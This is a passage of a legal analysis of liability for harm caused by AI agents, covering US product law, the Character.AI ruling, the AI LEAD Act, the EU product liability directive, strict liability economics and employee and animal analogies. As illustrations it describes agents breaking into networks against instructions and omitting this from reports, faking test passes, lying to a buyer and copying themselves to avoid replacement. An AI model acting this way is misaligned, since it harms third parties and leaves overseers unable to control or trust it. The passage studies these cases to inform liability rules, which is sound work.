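American product liability law applies to a model only if the model counts as a product. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of that law defines products as tangible goods, plus other things that companies distribute in a similar enough way. Ramakrishnan considers it unsettled whether software qualifies. In 2023, a federal court in California allowed product liability claims over certain features of social media platforms, while a state court there held that the platforms were not products. In 2025, a Missouri appeals court decided that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product.

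The best-known ruling on a chatbot concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* describes her suit as the first wrongful death lawsuit against an AI chatbot company.

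In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. The company had argued that its app was a service rather than a product. The judge distinguished the app from the words it produced. Courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products, and one had rejected a product liability claim over a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing. But Garcia also complained that the app did not check users' ages, offered no way to report problems and gave its characters human mannerisms. The judge held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects like these.

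The ruling gives later victims only weak support. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and the parties settled through mediation in January 2026, before any trial, so the court never decided whether the app was defective. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early victories like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

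Character.AI also deliberately designed its characters to sound human, so the ruling doesn't show how a court would treat an aim that nobody chose.

The judge's distinction between an app and its words would help the hospital patients, because a break-in is not an idea or an expression. The patients never used the model, but Florida has let foreseeable bystanders bring product claims since 1976. The buyer of the crashed car would have a weaker claim, because only the agent's words misled the buyer and product liability generally doesn't cover purely financial losses.

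Even a winning claim is worth little if the defendant can't pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. A statement quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* also mentioned "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds".

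### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle whether AI is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general sue developers in federal court. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports objections that the bill could stifle innovation and deter startups.

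*Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a section-by-section summary by Durbin and Hawley, lists four grounds for a claim: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and a product that is "unreasonably dangerous or defective". People harmed by a careful developer's system would probably rely on the last, which sounds the least dependent on carelessness, though a judge could easily read "unreasonably" as a reason to weigh costs and benefits again. The definition of an AI system includes "machine-defined objectives", so it would presumably cover a model that acquired its own aim.

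A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It could also be held liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. In the warned-deployer case, the hospital group neither modified nor misused the model. If the developer was solvent and in court, the judge would have to dismiss the hospital group from the federal claim, even though it was much more to blame than the developer. The patients could presumably still sue the hospital group for negligence under state law, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

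### The revised EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product. It replaces a product liability directive from 1985 and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the old rules. But an update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release, so an older AI model could come under the new rules with its next major update.

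Recital 13 of the European Union's adopted *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, and an AI provider as a manufacturer. Recitals explain the directive and guide judges, but don't bind them as the articles do. Information is not a product, so a publisher isn't liable under the directive for a mistake in an e-book. A manufacturer can't use a contract to escape liability to an injured person. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, which matters because many leading AI developers are American.

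The directive has one test of defectiveness instead of three kinds of defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The patients could argue that the public is entitled to expect a repair agent not to shut down other companies' machines, and they would not have to argue about recipes. The developer might reply that everyone knows agents sometimes misbehave, but under recital 31, a warning isn't enough to make an otherwise defective product safe.

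Courts could still weigh reasonableness indirectly, because they have to consider all the circumstances. In an airbag case under the 1985 directive, Germany's highest civil court asked whether a safer design had been technically possible and reasonable.

Article 7 also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. Under recital 32, a company that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" stays liable when that behavior does harm. This is about as close as any law comes to addressing unintended behavior directly. But it fits the careful-developer case imperfectly, because the recital is about learning after release, and the hospital model acquired its aim in training and then stayed the same. A court could reason that an aim nobody noticed before the accident was just as unexpected, but the developer would have grounds to object.

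Victims here benefit from every copy being identical, although that weakens a claim of manufacturing defect in the United States. Under recital 30, a court may treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If one group of patients proved the defect, victims at other hospitals would not need to prove it again.

### Presumptions without a careless act

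The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Article 10 eases that burden in several ways. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use. The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption.

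The careful developer would hand over its records and had followed the rules, so the patients would rely on the obvious malfunction. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes. A break-in that violates an explicit instruction seems comparable, but the developer could point out that nothing had broken down, since the model skilfully found a way into a network, switched off the right machine and left this out of its summary. For the patients to succeed on this point, a court would have to accept that a product can malfunction by working well toward the wrong goal.

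If the court refused, the patients could use another presumption. It applies when technical complexity makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. The patients could easily meet the difficulty condition, since even the developer can't explain how the model acquired its aim.

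Causation should be easier to prove than the defect. Once the defect is established, a court must presume that it caused any damage of a kind that typically results from it. Unlike the main presumption in the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, this one does not require a careless act.

### The state-of-the-art defense

Even if the patients prove their case, Article 11 exempts a manufacturer from liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This defense, known as the state-of-the-art or development risk defense, seems to fit the careful developer, because by assumption no known test would have exposed the model's aim.

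The standard is demanding because it depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not on what the manufacturer knew. A developer that overlooked a published test would lose, even if none of its competitors used that test either. A technique that a rival laboratory had kept secret presumably wouldn't count as accessible.

It is also unclear whether the specific defect or the general danger has to be undiscoverable. Nobody could have discovered this particular aim, although it was well known that models sometimes acquire hidden aims. Germany's highest civil court considered a similar problem in 1995, in a case where a reusable mineral water bottle had exploded and injured a child. The producer argued that no inspection could have found the flaw in that bottle, but the court rejected the defense because the danger of such bottles exploding was well known. If courts reason in the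 same way about AI, even a careful developer will be liable. The developer would answer that the German case concerned a manufacturing defect in a single bottle, so the argument would again depend on what counts as a model's design.

The defense also weakens over time. For software, the relevant knowledge includes anything that becomes available while the manufacturer controls the product, and that control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A developer that runs its model in its own cloud therefore never gives up control. If somebody publishes an adequate test a month after release, the developer can no longer use the defense for later accidents.

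The first accident may reveal the defect, so the patients in the careful-developer case might get nothing, while anyone the same model injured a month later would have a strong claim. This gives the developer a good reason to investigate quickly and correct or withdraw the model. The developer has much less reason to invent a test beforehand, since a new test would remove the defense for every model whose defect it could detect.

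The defense fails in the warned-deployer case because the developer already knew of the problem. The hospital group's inaction would not reduce what the developer owed the patients, since Article 13 rules out a reduction for the conduct of third parties. After paying the patients, the developer could try to recover some of the money from the hospital group under national law.

Countries can exclude the defense, so the outcome may depend on where the patients live. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), of the law firm Reed Smith, report that Finland will continue to exclude it, while most other countries' draft laws keep it. A country that doesn't already exclude it can do so only for specific types of product and must justify this in the public interest. AI agents might be one such type.

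Lanphear and colleagues also found that Finland and Sweden had dropped the word "excessive" from the presumption about difficult proof, which would make the presumption easier to use. The EU's highest court may have to decide whether this change is allowed. By September 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law.

### Models that nobody sold

American product liability applies only to products sold or otherwise distributed commercially. Ramakrishnan objects that much of the danger from advanced AI arises without any sale. A thief may steal a poorly protected model. A spy may intercept a model on its way to a government laboratory, or copy one from an outside tester with private access. A developer with no commercial motive may publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Negligence law can apply in each case, but product liability probably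 can't.

In his last example, which concerns internal use, a developer has an unreleased model promote its other chatbots on message boards. The model encourages a man's delusions about his brother until the man attacks him. The brother has no product claim because the developer never distributed the model. Hugging Face would face the same obstacle to a product claim over most of the July attack.

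Courts could stretch the definition of distribution to cover such cases, but Ramakrishnan warns of side effects. Product liability extends to everyone in the chain that supplies a defective product, so if publishing a free model counted as distribution, a hobbyist who built a free app on it could be liable for the model's defects along with the company that trained it. He concludes that product liability can supplement negligence but can't replace it.

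The objection is weaker against legislation. The AI LEAD Act's definition of a developer includes someone who builds a system for their own use. The EU directive also covers companies that make a product for themselves and put it into service in the EU as part of their business. The directive would not cover a stolen model, because it exempts manufacturers that never released the product. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a paid product, the company is liable for the software's defects instead of the original author.

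Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive even if OpenAI had run its tests in Europe, because the directive compensates only natural persons.

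## Strict liability and the amount of AI activity

In a product liability claim, the patients who missed their medicines would have to prove that the careful developer's model was defective. Under a stricter rule, they would have to prove only that it caused their injuries. People often defend such a rule as fair. For example, Desai argues in *‘Strict liability’* that it would move risk from the public to the companies that hope to make fortunes from AI. Economists also argue that strict liability affects how many AI agents a company runs, as well as how carefully it runs them.

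### Shavell's model

A driver can have fewer accidents by driving more carefully or by driving less. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell distinguished the care level, which is how many precautions someone takes on each trip, from the activity level, which is how many trips they make. Under negligence, careful drivers owe nothing for the accidents they still cause, so those accidents give them no financial reason to drive less. Under strict liability, they pay for every accident they cause, so they will make a trip only if it is worth more to them than the damage it does on average.

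Companies that run AI agents face the same two choices. Suppose a developer could deploy a model at four businesses, and the deployments are worth 40, 30, 20 and 10 to the developer and its customers. For each deployment, precautions cost 5 and cut the expected harm to other people from 40 to 20. No known precaution would reduce the harm further.

The developer takes the precautions under either rule, because spending 5 frees it from liability for harm of 40 under negligence and reduces its damages by 20 under strict liability. But the two rules lead to different numbers of deployments.

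Under negligence, a careful developer pays no damages, so each deployment costs it only the 5 for precautions. All four deployments are worth more than 5, so it runs them all. Together they are worth 100, but the precautions cost 20 and the expected harm is 80, so society gains nothing. Under strict liability, each deployment costs the developer 25 in precautions and expected damages, so it runs only the two that are worth more than 25. Those two are worth 70 together and cost 50 in precautions and expected harm, so society gains 20.

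| Value of the deployment | Net value after precautions and harm | Net value if outsiders also gain 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 25 |
| 30 | 5 | 15 |
| 20 | −5 | 5 |
| 10 | −15 | −5 |
| Total for the best two | 20 | 40 |
| Total for the best three | 15 | 45 |
| Total for all four | 0 | 40 |

A court applying negligence could in theory reach the better result by ruling that the last two deployments were careless, but it would have to know what each one was worth. Even a jury that would call releasing a particular model careless is very unlikely to decide that a company with 20,000 agents should have run only 12,000.

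Shavell's argument is strongest when the victims are strangers. Customers who know a product is dangerous will pay less for it, so its maker loses sales even if it owes no damages. The injured patients had no contract with the developer or the hospital group, so they couldn't pressure either one by going elsewhere.

### Benefits to outsiders

The first version of the example leaves out people who benefit without paying. Ramakrishnan quotes an April 2026 announcement in which Anthropic reported that one of its models had found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Fixing such flaws protects everyone who uses the software, including people who never pay Anthropic. His objection that strict liability may lead developers to hold back useful abilities is based on benefits like these.

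Suppose each of the four deployments also brings outsiders a benefit of 10. Running three deployments is now best, with a total value of 45. But the developer doesn't receive the outsiders' benefit, so it still runs four under negligence and two under strict liability. The total value is 40 under either rule.

The tie depends on outsiders gaining 10 per deployment. If they gained 5, strict liability would give 30 and negligence 20. If they gained 15, strict liability would give 50 and negligence 60. When the values of the deployments are evenly spread, as they are here, strict liability does better if outsiders gain less than half of the expected harm that remains after precautions. Nobody can measure either amount for real AI agents with much confidence, so the objection is serious, but it doesn't show that negligence is the better rule.

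A subsidy of the kind Weil suggested would solve the problem in this example. If the government paid the developer 10 per deployment and kept liability strict, the developer would run three deployments. The subsidy works here only because every deployment brings outsiders the same benefit, so Ramakrishnan's objection to a general subsidy doesn't arise.

Ramakrishnan finds a strict rule less objectionable if it covers only clear malfunctions, but this narrower rule could still lead to too few deployments. If all the harm in the example came from break-ins like the one in the careful-developer case, the developer would still ignore what outsiders gain from the third deployment.

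### The legal test for abnormally dangerous activities

American courts already apply strict liability to some activities. In Weil's examples, people who blast rock with dynamite or keep a pet tiger have to pay for the resulting injuries even if they took reasonable precautions. The rule for dangerous activities grew out of *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), in which English judges held a mill owner liable after water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbor's mine.

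Many state courts follow section 520 of the American Law Institute's second restatement of tort law, from 1977, which lists six factors for a judge to weigh:

1. The activity creates a high degree of risk.
2. Any harm is likely to be great.
3. Reasonable care can't eliminate the risk.
4. The activity is not a matter of common usage.
5. The activity is inappropriate to the place where it happens.
6. The dangers outweigh the activity's value to the community.

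Section 20 of the third restatement, from 2010, has only two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be a matter of common usage.

The requirement about remaining risk fits Shavell's model well. If care could remove nearly all the danger, a negligence rule would be enough, because companies would have reason to take that care. If a lot of danger remains despite care, people can reduce it further only by doing less of the activity, doing it somewhere else or inventing a better method. The requirement about common usage explains why careful drivers aren't strictly liable, although driving kills many people. Most adults drive, so they impose similar risks on one another and share the benefits.

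The sixth factor also lets a judge consider benefits to outsiders. In a state that follows the older test, an AI company could argue against strict liability by citing the software flaws its model has found.

### Does frontier AI qualify?

Weil argues that courts should treat the creation of "powerful new intelligent systems that we do not understand" as abnormally dangerous. The law professor Renee Henson defended strict liability for catastrophic harm caused by AI models in a 2024 *Temple Law Review* article. Porcaro (2026) uses the doctrine's older term, "ultrahazardous", in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*. He notes that developers themselves say models are getting better at hacking and guardrails are bound to be imperfect. He reasons that some danger to other people's computers therefore remains whatever the developer does, as it does with handling nuclear waste.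 He adds that, under strict liability, judges and juries would no longer have to decipher the latest research to decide what reasonable care requires.

The attack on Hugging Face is a rather poor example, though Porcaro calls it a perfect one, because it doesn't show that ordinary care is insufficient. He mentions himself that OpenAI had tested the model with few safeguards, and the company could probably have prevented most of the damage with tools it already had.

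A well-known railway case, *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), was decided on this point. A tank car leaked a toxic, flammable chemical in a rail yard near Chicago, and the railway spent nearly $1 million cleaning it up. The railway argued that the chemical's manufacturer was strictly liable for shipping it through a city. Judge Richard Posner disagreed, because the leak had apparently resulted from carelessness with the car, and a carefully maintained car would very rarely leak. An AI developer could make the same argument against strict liability, because models differ widely in how often they cheat, which suggests that care has a large effect.

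Supporters of strict liability can reasonably reply that even a large reduction in risk can leave a large risk. Whether the remaining risk is large may depend on what a judge counts as the activity. A single run of a well-tested agent is presumably much safer than a dynamite blast, but a company that runs agents in enormous numbers could be almost certain to injure someone within a year. The same is true of driving, where each trip is fairly safe but a nation's trips together cause many injuries. Courts can exclude driving from strict liability, however, because it is a matter of common usage.

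It's unclear whether they would exclude AI on the same ground, because using a chatbot is common but only a handful of companies train the most powerful models. In *Klein v. Pyrodyne* (1991), Washington State's highest court held a company strictly liable for an accident at a public fireworks display, partly because few people conduct such displays, even though crowds watch them. On that reasoning, frontier AI development is uncommon too. But a comment in the third restatement treats transmitting electricity as common usage, even though only a few companies do it, because the wires reach nearly everyone's home. AI was closer to fireworks a few years ago, but it is becoming more like electricity as more people use it.

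Another limit, which Porcaro acknowledges, is that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to activities that risk injuries and property damage, rather than financial loss or stolen data. Hugging Face and the buyer of the crashed car would therefore have trouble using it. The patients suffered bodily injury, so they could use it if a judge accepted that developing such models was abnormally dangerous.

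The injury must also result from the kind of danger that makes the activity abnormal. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened mother mink on a distant farm, and they killed their young. The farmer lost his strict liability claim because the dangers that make blasting abnormal are flying rock and violent shaking. The patients would meet this requirement more easily, since breaking into other people's systems is exactly what people worry agents might do.

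### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

Legislators could decide the question instead of judges. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill that the nonprofit published in July for American states to adopt, would declare the development, training and release of frontier AI models abnormally dangerous. A developer would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which means one of the following:

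- the deaths of at least 100 people
- substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage

Deaths and injuries count toward the threshold whether they happen in a single event or add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models. The bill covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) in a training run, though each state could choose a different figure. The model must also be able to perform tasks in at least two areas of human thought and to cause catastrophic harm.

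A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model "acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design". This goes further than California's AB 316, which still lets a developer argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The rule is milder for models with published weights, since it covers only reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a short summary of the bill, gives several reasons for it. One is that victims can't prove negligence or a defect when only a few companies have access to the evidence. Another is that "we can't trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care", but the explanation beneath it is about a different problem, the risk that remains even with safeguards. If companies are careless, better enforcement of negligence law might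 be enough, whereas only the remaining risk calls for strict liability.

The injured patients would probably get nothing directly from this bill, because there are far fewer than 500 of them. Their lawyers could argue that the model disrupted critical infrastructure, but switching off one drug-ordering machine for a night seems too minor. The patients' chances would improve if the same developer's models had injured hundreds of other people that year. A developer that runs more agents is more likely to reach the threshold, so the bill discourages activity somewhat. But the effect is very uneven, because a developer owes nothing under the bill if its models injure 400 people in a year, but may have to pay for all the injuries if the number reaches 500.

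The patients might still have a common-law claim. The bill would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous "within the meaning of the common law", and it preserves every other claim. The common-law rule has no 500-victim threshold, so the patients could sue under it and cite the legislature's declaration. The institute seems not to have intended this, since its summary describes the activity as ultrahazardous only when a model causes catastrophic harm. A state that adopted the bill would do well to clarify whether it allows such suits.

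The bill exempts deployers, although victims could still sue them under other laws. If a hospital group ignored the developer's warning and a catastrophe followed, the developer would be strictly liable and the hospital group would not. The bill also voids any contract term that would make the hospital group reimburse the developer. The institute wants to protect small businesses that can't test or repair the models they use, which is reasonable. But the hospital group only needed to restrict the agent's network access. The developer could still influence customers by charging more to those who left that access open, or by no longer serving them.

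### The CLAIM Act

On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Her press release, which Targeted News Service republished, calls it a discussion draft, which lawmakers circulate before introducing a bill. The draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. The hospital patients are such third parties.

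According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a separate framework for "catastrophic" risks the same day.

The Hawley–Murphy bill, by contrast, would not hold developers liable if they had reasonable safeguards. In the example with four deployments, such a developer would run all four under the Hawley–Murphy bill and two under Trahan's.

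The Trump administration also prefers liability to new regulation. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, think existing liability laws ensure safety better than new rules would. But a developer that took reasonable care would usually owe nothing under existing negligence law, so Bessent's statement, taken literally, is closer to Trahan's draft than to that law.

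### Too little AI, or AI somewhere else

Critics fear that strict liability would deter useful AI as well as dangerous AI. Weil replies that if the benefits of fast development exceed the risks, developers and their customers should be willing to continue at roughly the same pace and pay for the harm, partly through higher prices. Liability would slow them down only when the expected harm came close to the benefits, which is when society should want them to slow down. He is right in the first version of the example, because the two most valuable deployments go ahead and the two that do more harm than good do not.

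His reply is weaker when outsiders benefit, because customers won't pay for other people's gains. Nuclear power shows how much a country can lose this way. Weil writes that American policy almost entirely stifled nuclear energy, even though nuclear plants have proved much safer than those burning coal or gas. The people who would have breathed cleaner air didn't decide whether to build reactors. But the nuclear example is poor evidence against strict liability in particular, because Congress capped the industry's liability in 1957 and tightened regulation in the 1970s. Weil would not copy that regulation for AI, because he thinks nobody yet knows which rules would make frontier models safe.

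Developers also escape liability for some of the harm they do, and this can offset the benefits they don't receive. Weil's examples include election interference and misinformation, for which no individual could sue in tort. Suppose victims in the four-deployment example recover only half of their losses. Each deployment then costs the developer 15 under strict liability, so the developer runs three. If outsiders gain 10 from each deployment, three is the best number. This would be a coincidence, since nothing makes the missing damages match the missing benefits, but it shows that strict liability in practice needn't deter too much activity.

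A developer could also respond by moving abroad, or lose business to a foreign competitor. Suppose the two deployments that strict liability discourages go to a foreign company that takes no precautions and never pays damages. Each then causes expected harm of 40. The total falls from 20 to −30, which is worse than under negligence.

Weil takes this danger seriously but points out that foreign developers would still be liable for harming people in countries with strict rules. A developer that wanted to sell agents to American hospitals would gain little by moving its office abroad. The Future of Life Institute's bill would apply whenever a resident of the state suffered the harm, wherever the developer was based. Collecting damages is harder if the developer has few assets in the victim's country, so Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments.

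Business could also move between companies in the same country. Under the institute's bill, a developer that trained its models with slightly less than 10²⁶ operations would escape strict liability, even if its models were just as dangerous. The threshold could do more harm than good if customers moved from a careful large developer to a careless small one, especially if the small one couldn't pay a large judgment. The bill does prevent the simplest evasions by covering companies under common control and developers whose models others have modified. Trahan's approach of making developers responsible for their agents' harm might avoid the problem if it applied to developers of every size.

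Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 article by Matthew Scherer, who argued that strict liability should ordinarily apply to AI that a dedicated agency has not certified as safe. This compromise would give developers a reason to submit their models for testing. But if certified developers were liable only for negligence, they would again have no financial reason to limit the number of agents they ran.

### Research into better precautions

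In the careful-developer case, the patients needed a test that nobody had invented. Strict liability gives a developer more reason to invent one. Suppose a new test would cost 2 per deployment and cut the expected harm from 20 to 8. Under strict liability, each deployment would then cost the developer 15 instead of 25. The developer would save 20 in total on the two deployments it already runs, and gain 5 by starting the third, which is worth 20. It should therefore be willing to spend up to 25 on inventing the test. In the version without benefits to outsiders, society gains the same amount, because the net value rises from 20 to 45.

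Under negligence, the same developer would lose money by inventing the test. It already takes all known precautions and pays no damages, so making its models safer saves it nothing. Once the test existed, a court could decide that reasonable care required it, since spending 2 on each deployment prevents harm of 12. The developer would then have to pay another 8 to test all four deployments, even though society would gain 40 from the invention.

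The contrast is a little too sharp, because companies other than the developers can also invent tests. If courts applying negligence required developers to buy safety tests, the businesses selling them could profit, as radio makers presumably did after tug owners lost *The T.J. Hooper*. Developers also want reliable products and good reputations. But they know their own models best, and negligence gives them little financial reason to look for dangers that no known test reveals. Discovering a danger can increase their liability, because a developer that knows of it has to respond. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the danger, so early knowledge mostly helps it avoid accidents. It may still be reluctant to publish what it finds, since victims could use it to prove that the developer's model had injured them.

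Strict liability alone would not lead developers to do enough safety research. Weil describes this research as a public good, meaning that many people benefit from it and its producer can't easily charge them. Suppose the new test would be worth 25 to each of four developers, or 100 in total. If rivals could copy it for free, no single developer would spend 60 to invent it. They could share the cost, but each would be tempted to wait for the others to pay. Weil suggests that governments could offer subsidies, such as prizes for major breakthroughs, and that private donors, who already fund a good deal of safety research, could add to them.

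## Employees, animals and legal persons as models for liability

Courts have dealt with harm caused by employees and animals for centuries. Both have aims of their own, unlike the reservoirs and dynamite for which the law of dangerous activities developed. Some lawyers therefore propose treating an AI agent like an employee or a dog. Others propose that the AI itself have legal duties, own property or even face criminal conviction.

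### The employee who disobeys

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was not at fault. If a delivery driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the driver's company without showing that it hired or trained the driver badly. The company profits from the deliveries, can usually afford to pay and is well placed to supervise its drivers. The driver is also liable, but rarely has much money.

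An employer is liable only for wrongs an employee commits within the scope of employment. Under the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, which Ramakrishnan quotes, an act falls outside that scope if it is part of a separate course of action that the employee doesn't intend to benefit the employer in any way. In 1834 an English judge described such a servant as "going on a frolic of his own", and lawyers still call this a frolic.

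An employer can still be liable when an employee disobeys an instruction. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the path of a rival company's bus, although his company had told its drivers not to obstruct others. The company had to pay because he was competing for passengers, which was part of his job. By contrast, Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an auditor with a grudge who had published the payroll data of almost 100,000 colleagues. His job gave him access to the data, but he published it to hurt his employer.

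The hospital model is more like the bus driver. It ignored an instruction, but it was getting rid of fault reports, and the hospital group had deployed it to deal with faults. The used-car agent is an easier case because it lied to sell a car. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are harder to classify. They were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set, but a faked pass was worthless to OpenAI.

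An agent that copied itself to a rented server so that nobody could replace it would look more like the auditor. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation while buying party supplies for someone. The less an agent's aims have to do with its job, the more likely a court is to call its conduct a frolic, so victims in some of the worst cases of misalignment could be unable to recover damages through vicarious liability.

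Some American courts use a broader test that might help. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship opened valves on the dry dock that held it, damaging the dock. His act served no Coast Guard purpose, but the government had to pay because damage by sailors coming and going was a characteristic risk of its activities. A court could similarly reason that unwanted aims are a characteristic risk of running AI agents.

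It is also unclear who the employer would be. The hospital group gives the agent its daily work and benefits from it, while the developer is more like the college that trained it. In the careful-developer case, the hospital group might have to pay for everything and the developer nothing, even though the hospital group followed all its instructions. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is even less like an employer, because other people run it for their own purposes.

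Legislators can avoid this problem by naming the developer as the liable party. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 Rhode Island bill that would make developers of certain models strictly liable for some injuries to third parties. The bill would apply when the model's conduct would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a sane adult had done the same. The patients could probably sue under such a law, because the break-in would be a crime if a person had done it.

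If courts treated agents as independent contractors instead, users could escape liability more easily. A homeowner generally isn't liable when a roofer drops a tile on a passer-by, because the homeowner doesn't control how the roofer works. *Acting with AI* would use the contractor test when a user and an agent plan a task together, and ordinary product law when the agent is merely a tool. It puts "autonomous drift" in a separate category, and that category seems to describe the hospital model's break-in better. If courts applied the contractor test to such a case, a user could perversely face less liability for having given the agent more freedom, because the user would have less control over it.

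### What "reasonable" means for a model

An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a wrong. For intentional wrongs, Ramakrishnan sees little difficulty treating a model as the wrongdoer. Vicarious liability appeals to him mainly because treating the model this way could fill many of the gaps he calls remedial black holes. For example, the buyer of the crashed car could recover the $4,000 from the dealership without proving that anyone there was careless.

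Negligence is much harder to judge, because a court would have to decide what a reasonable model would have done. Some scholars propose comparing a model's error rate with that of competent humans. Under this rule, a model that misdiagnoses 3% of patients counts as careful if doctors misdiagnose 5%, and the patients it harms get no compensation, even if the developer knew of a cheap way to cut the rate to 1%.

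Ramakrishnan points out that the comparison becomes circular once nearly all competent doctors use the same model, because the model's own errors then set the standard. Some jobs also have no human counterpart. If an assistant that runs every device in a house burns the house down, there is no obvious group of people to compare it with. A court could compare it with other AI systems, but he sees no principled way to choose between those with the same design, the same task or the same computing power.

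His broader objection is that a court should examine whether the developer behaved reasonably, not whether the model did. Suppose a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. If the model made this up, a court might call the model negligent. But if the model relied on a faulty database the developer supplied, it arguably behaved reasonably, and the developer would escape vicarious liability for its own mistake.

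Vicarious liability could also lead developers to choose worse precautions. A developer that wants to keep criminals from using its model's hacking skills could train the model to refuse suspicious requests, or it could check users' identities. If liability depends on how the model behaves, the developer has a reason to prefer training, even if identity checks would prevent more crime.

These examples are good reasons not to let vicarious liability replace negligence, but they are weaker reasons not to use vicarious liability for misalignment, since most of them concern mistakes and misuse. We can tell without a statistical baseline that the hospital model's break-in would be wrong if a technician had done it. The remaining dispute in that case is whether a careful company should have to pay, which is also the dispute over strict liability.

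### Wild animals, domestic animals and their keepers

A human employee who breaks into a network can be fired or imprisoned. Vicarious liability imposes no comparable penalty on an AI model, so it can influence the model only through the companies that train and run it. Liability for animals works the same way. Medieval courts sometimes tried animals, but modern courts hold only their keepers liable.

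Under the traditional common-law rule, the keeper of a wild animal, such as a tiger, is strictly liable for injuries it causes. The keeper of a domestic animal, such as a dog, is strictly liable only if they knew or had reason to know that the animal was unusually dangerous. This is often called the "one free bite" rule, although a dog that has lunged at visitors may have given its owner enough warning before it bites anyone. Many American states have since made owners strictly liable for a dog's first bite.

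If AI agents counted as wild animals, the patients in the careful-developer case could recover without proving carelessness. Under the traditional rule for domestic animals, they would lose because nobody had reason to suspect this particular model, even though everyone knew that some models acquire hidden aims, just as everyone knows that some dogs bite. In the warned-deployer case, the developer had informed the hospital group by letter of the equivalent of an earlier bite, so the group would be strictly liable under either rule.

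The rule for domestic animals might work better for models than for dogs in one respect. Every copy of the hospital model has the same weights, so one reported break-in warns keepers about all the copies, whereas one dog's bite reveals little about other dogs. However, the rule also gives keepers a reason to avoid checking closely for dangers, since learning of one creates liability. The words "reason to know" only partly solve this problem, because a hidden aim may give no outward sign until someone tests for it.

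A breeder usually isn't liable as a keeper after selling a dog. This makes sense for dogs because the buyer can train and restrain the animal. The hospital group could restrict the model's network access, but it couldn't retrain the model or find out what it was pursuing. Copying animal law closely would therefore shield the developer, which knew the most about the model.

The old rules are more useful for a model that escapes. Under the American Law Institute's second restatement of tort law, the keeper of a wild animal stops being liable if the animal is of a native species and has returned to living in the wild. The keeper of a foreign species remains liable, so a zoo in Ohio would still be liable for an escaped lion. By analogy, a developer would remain liable for a model that copied itself onto other people's servers.

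### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

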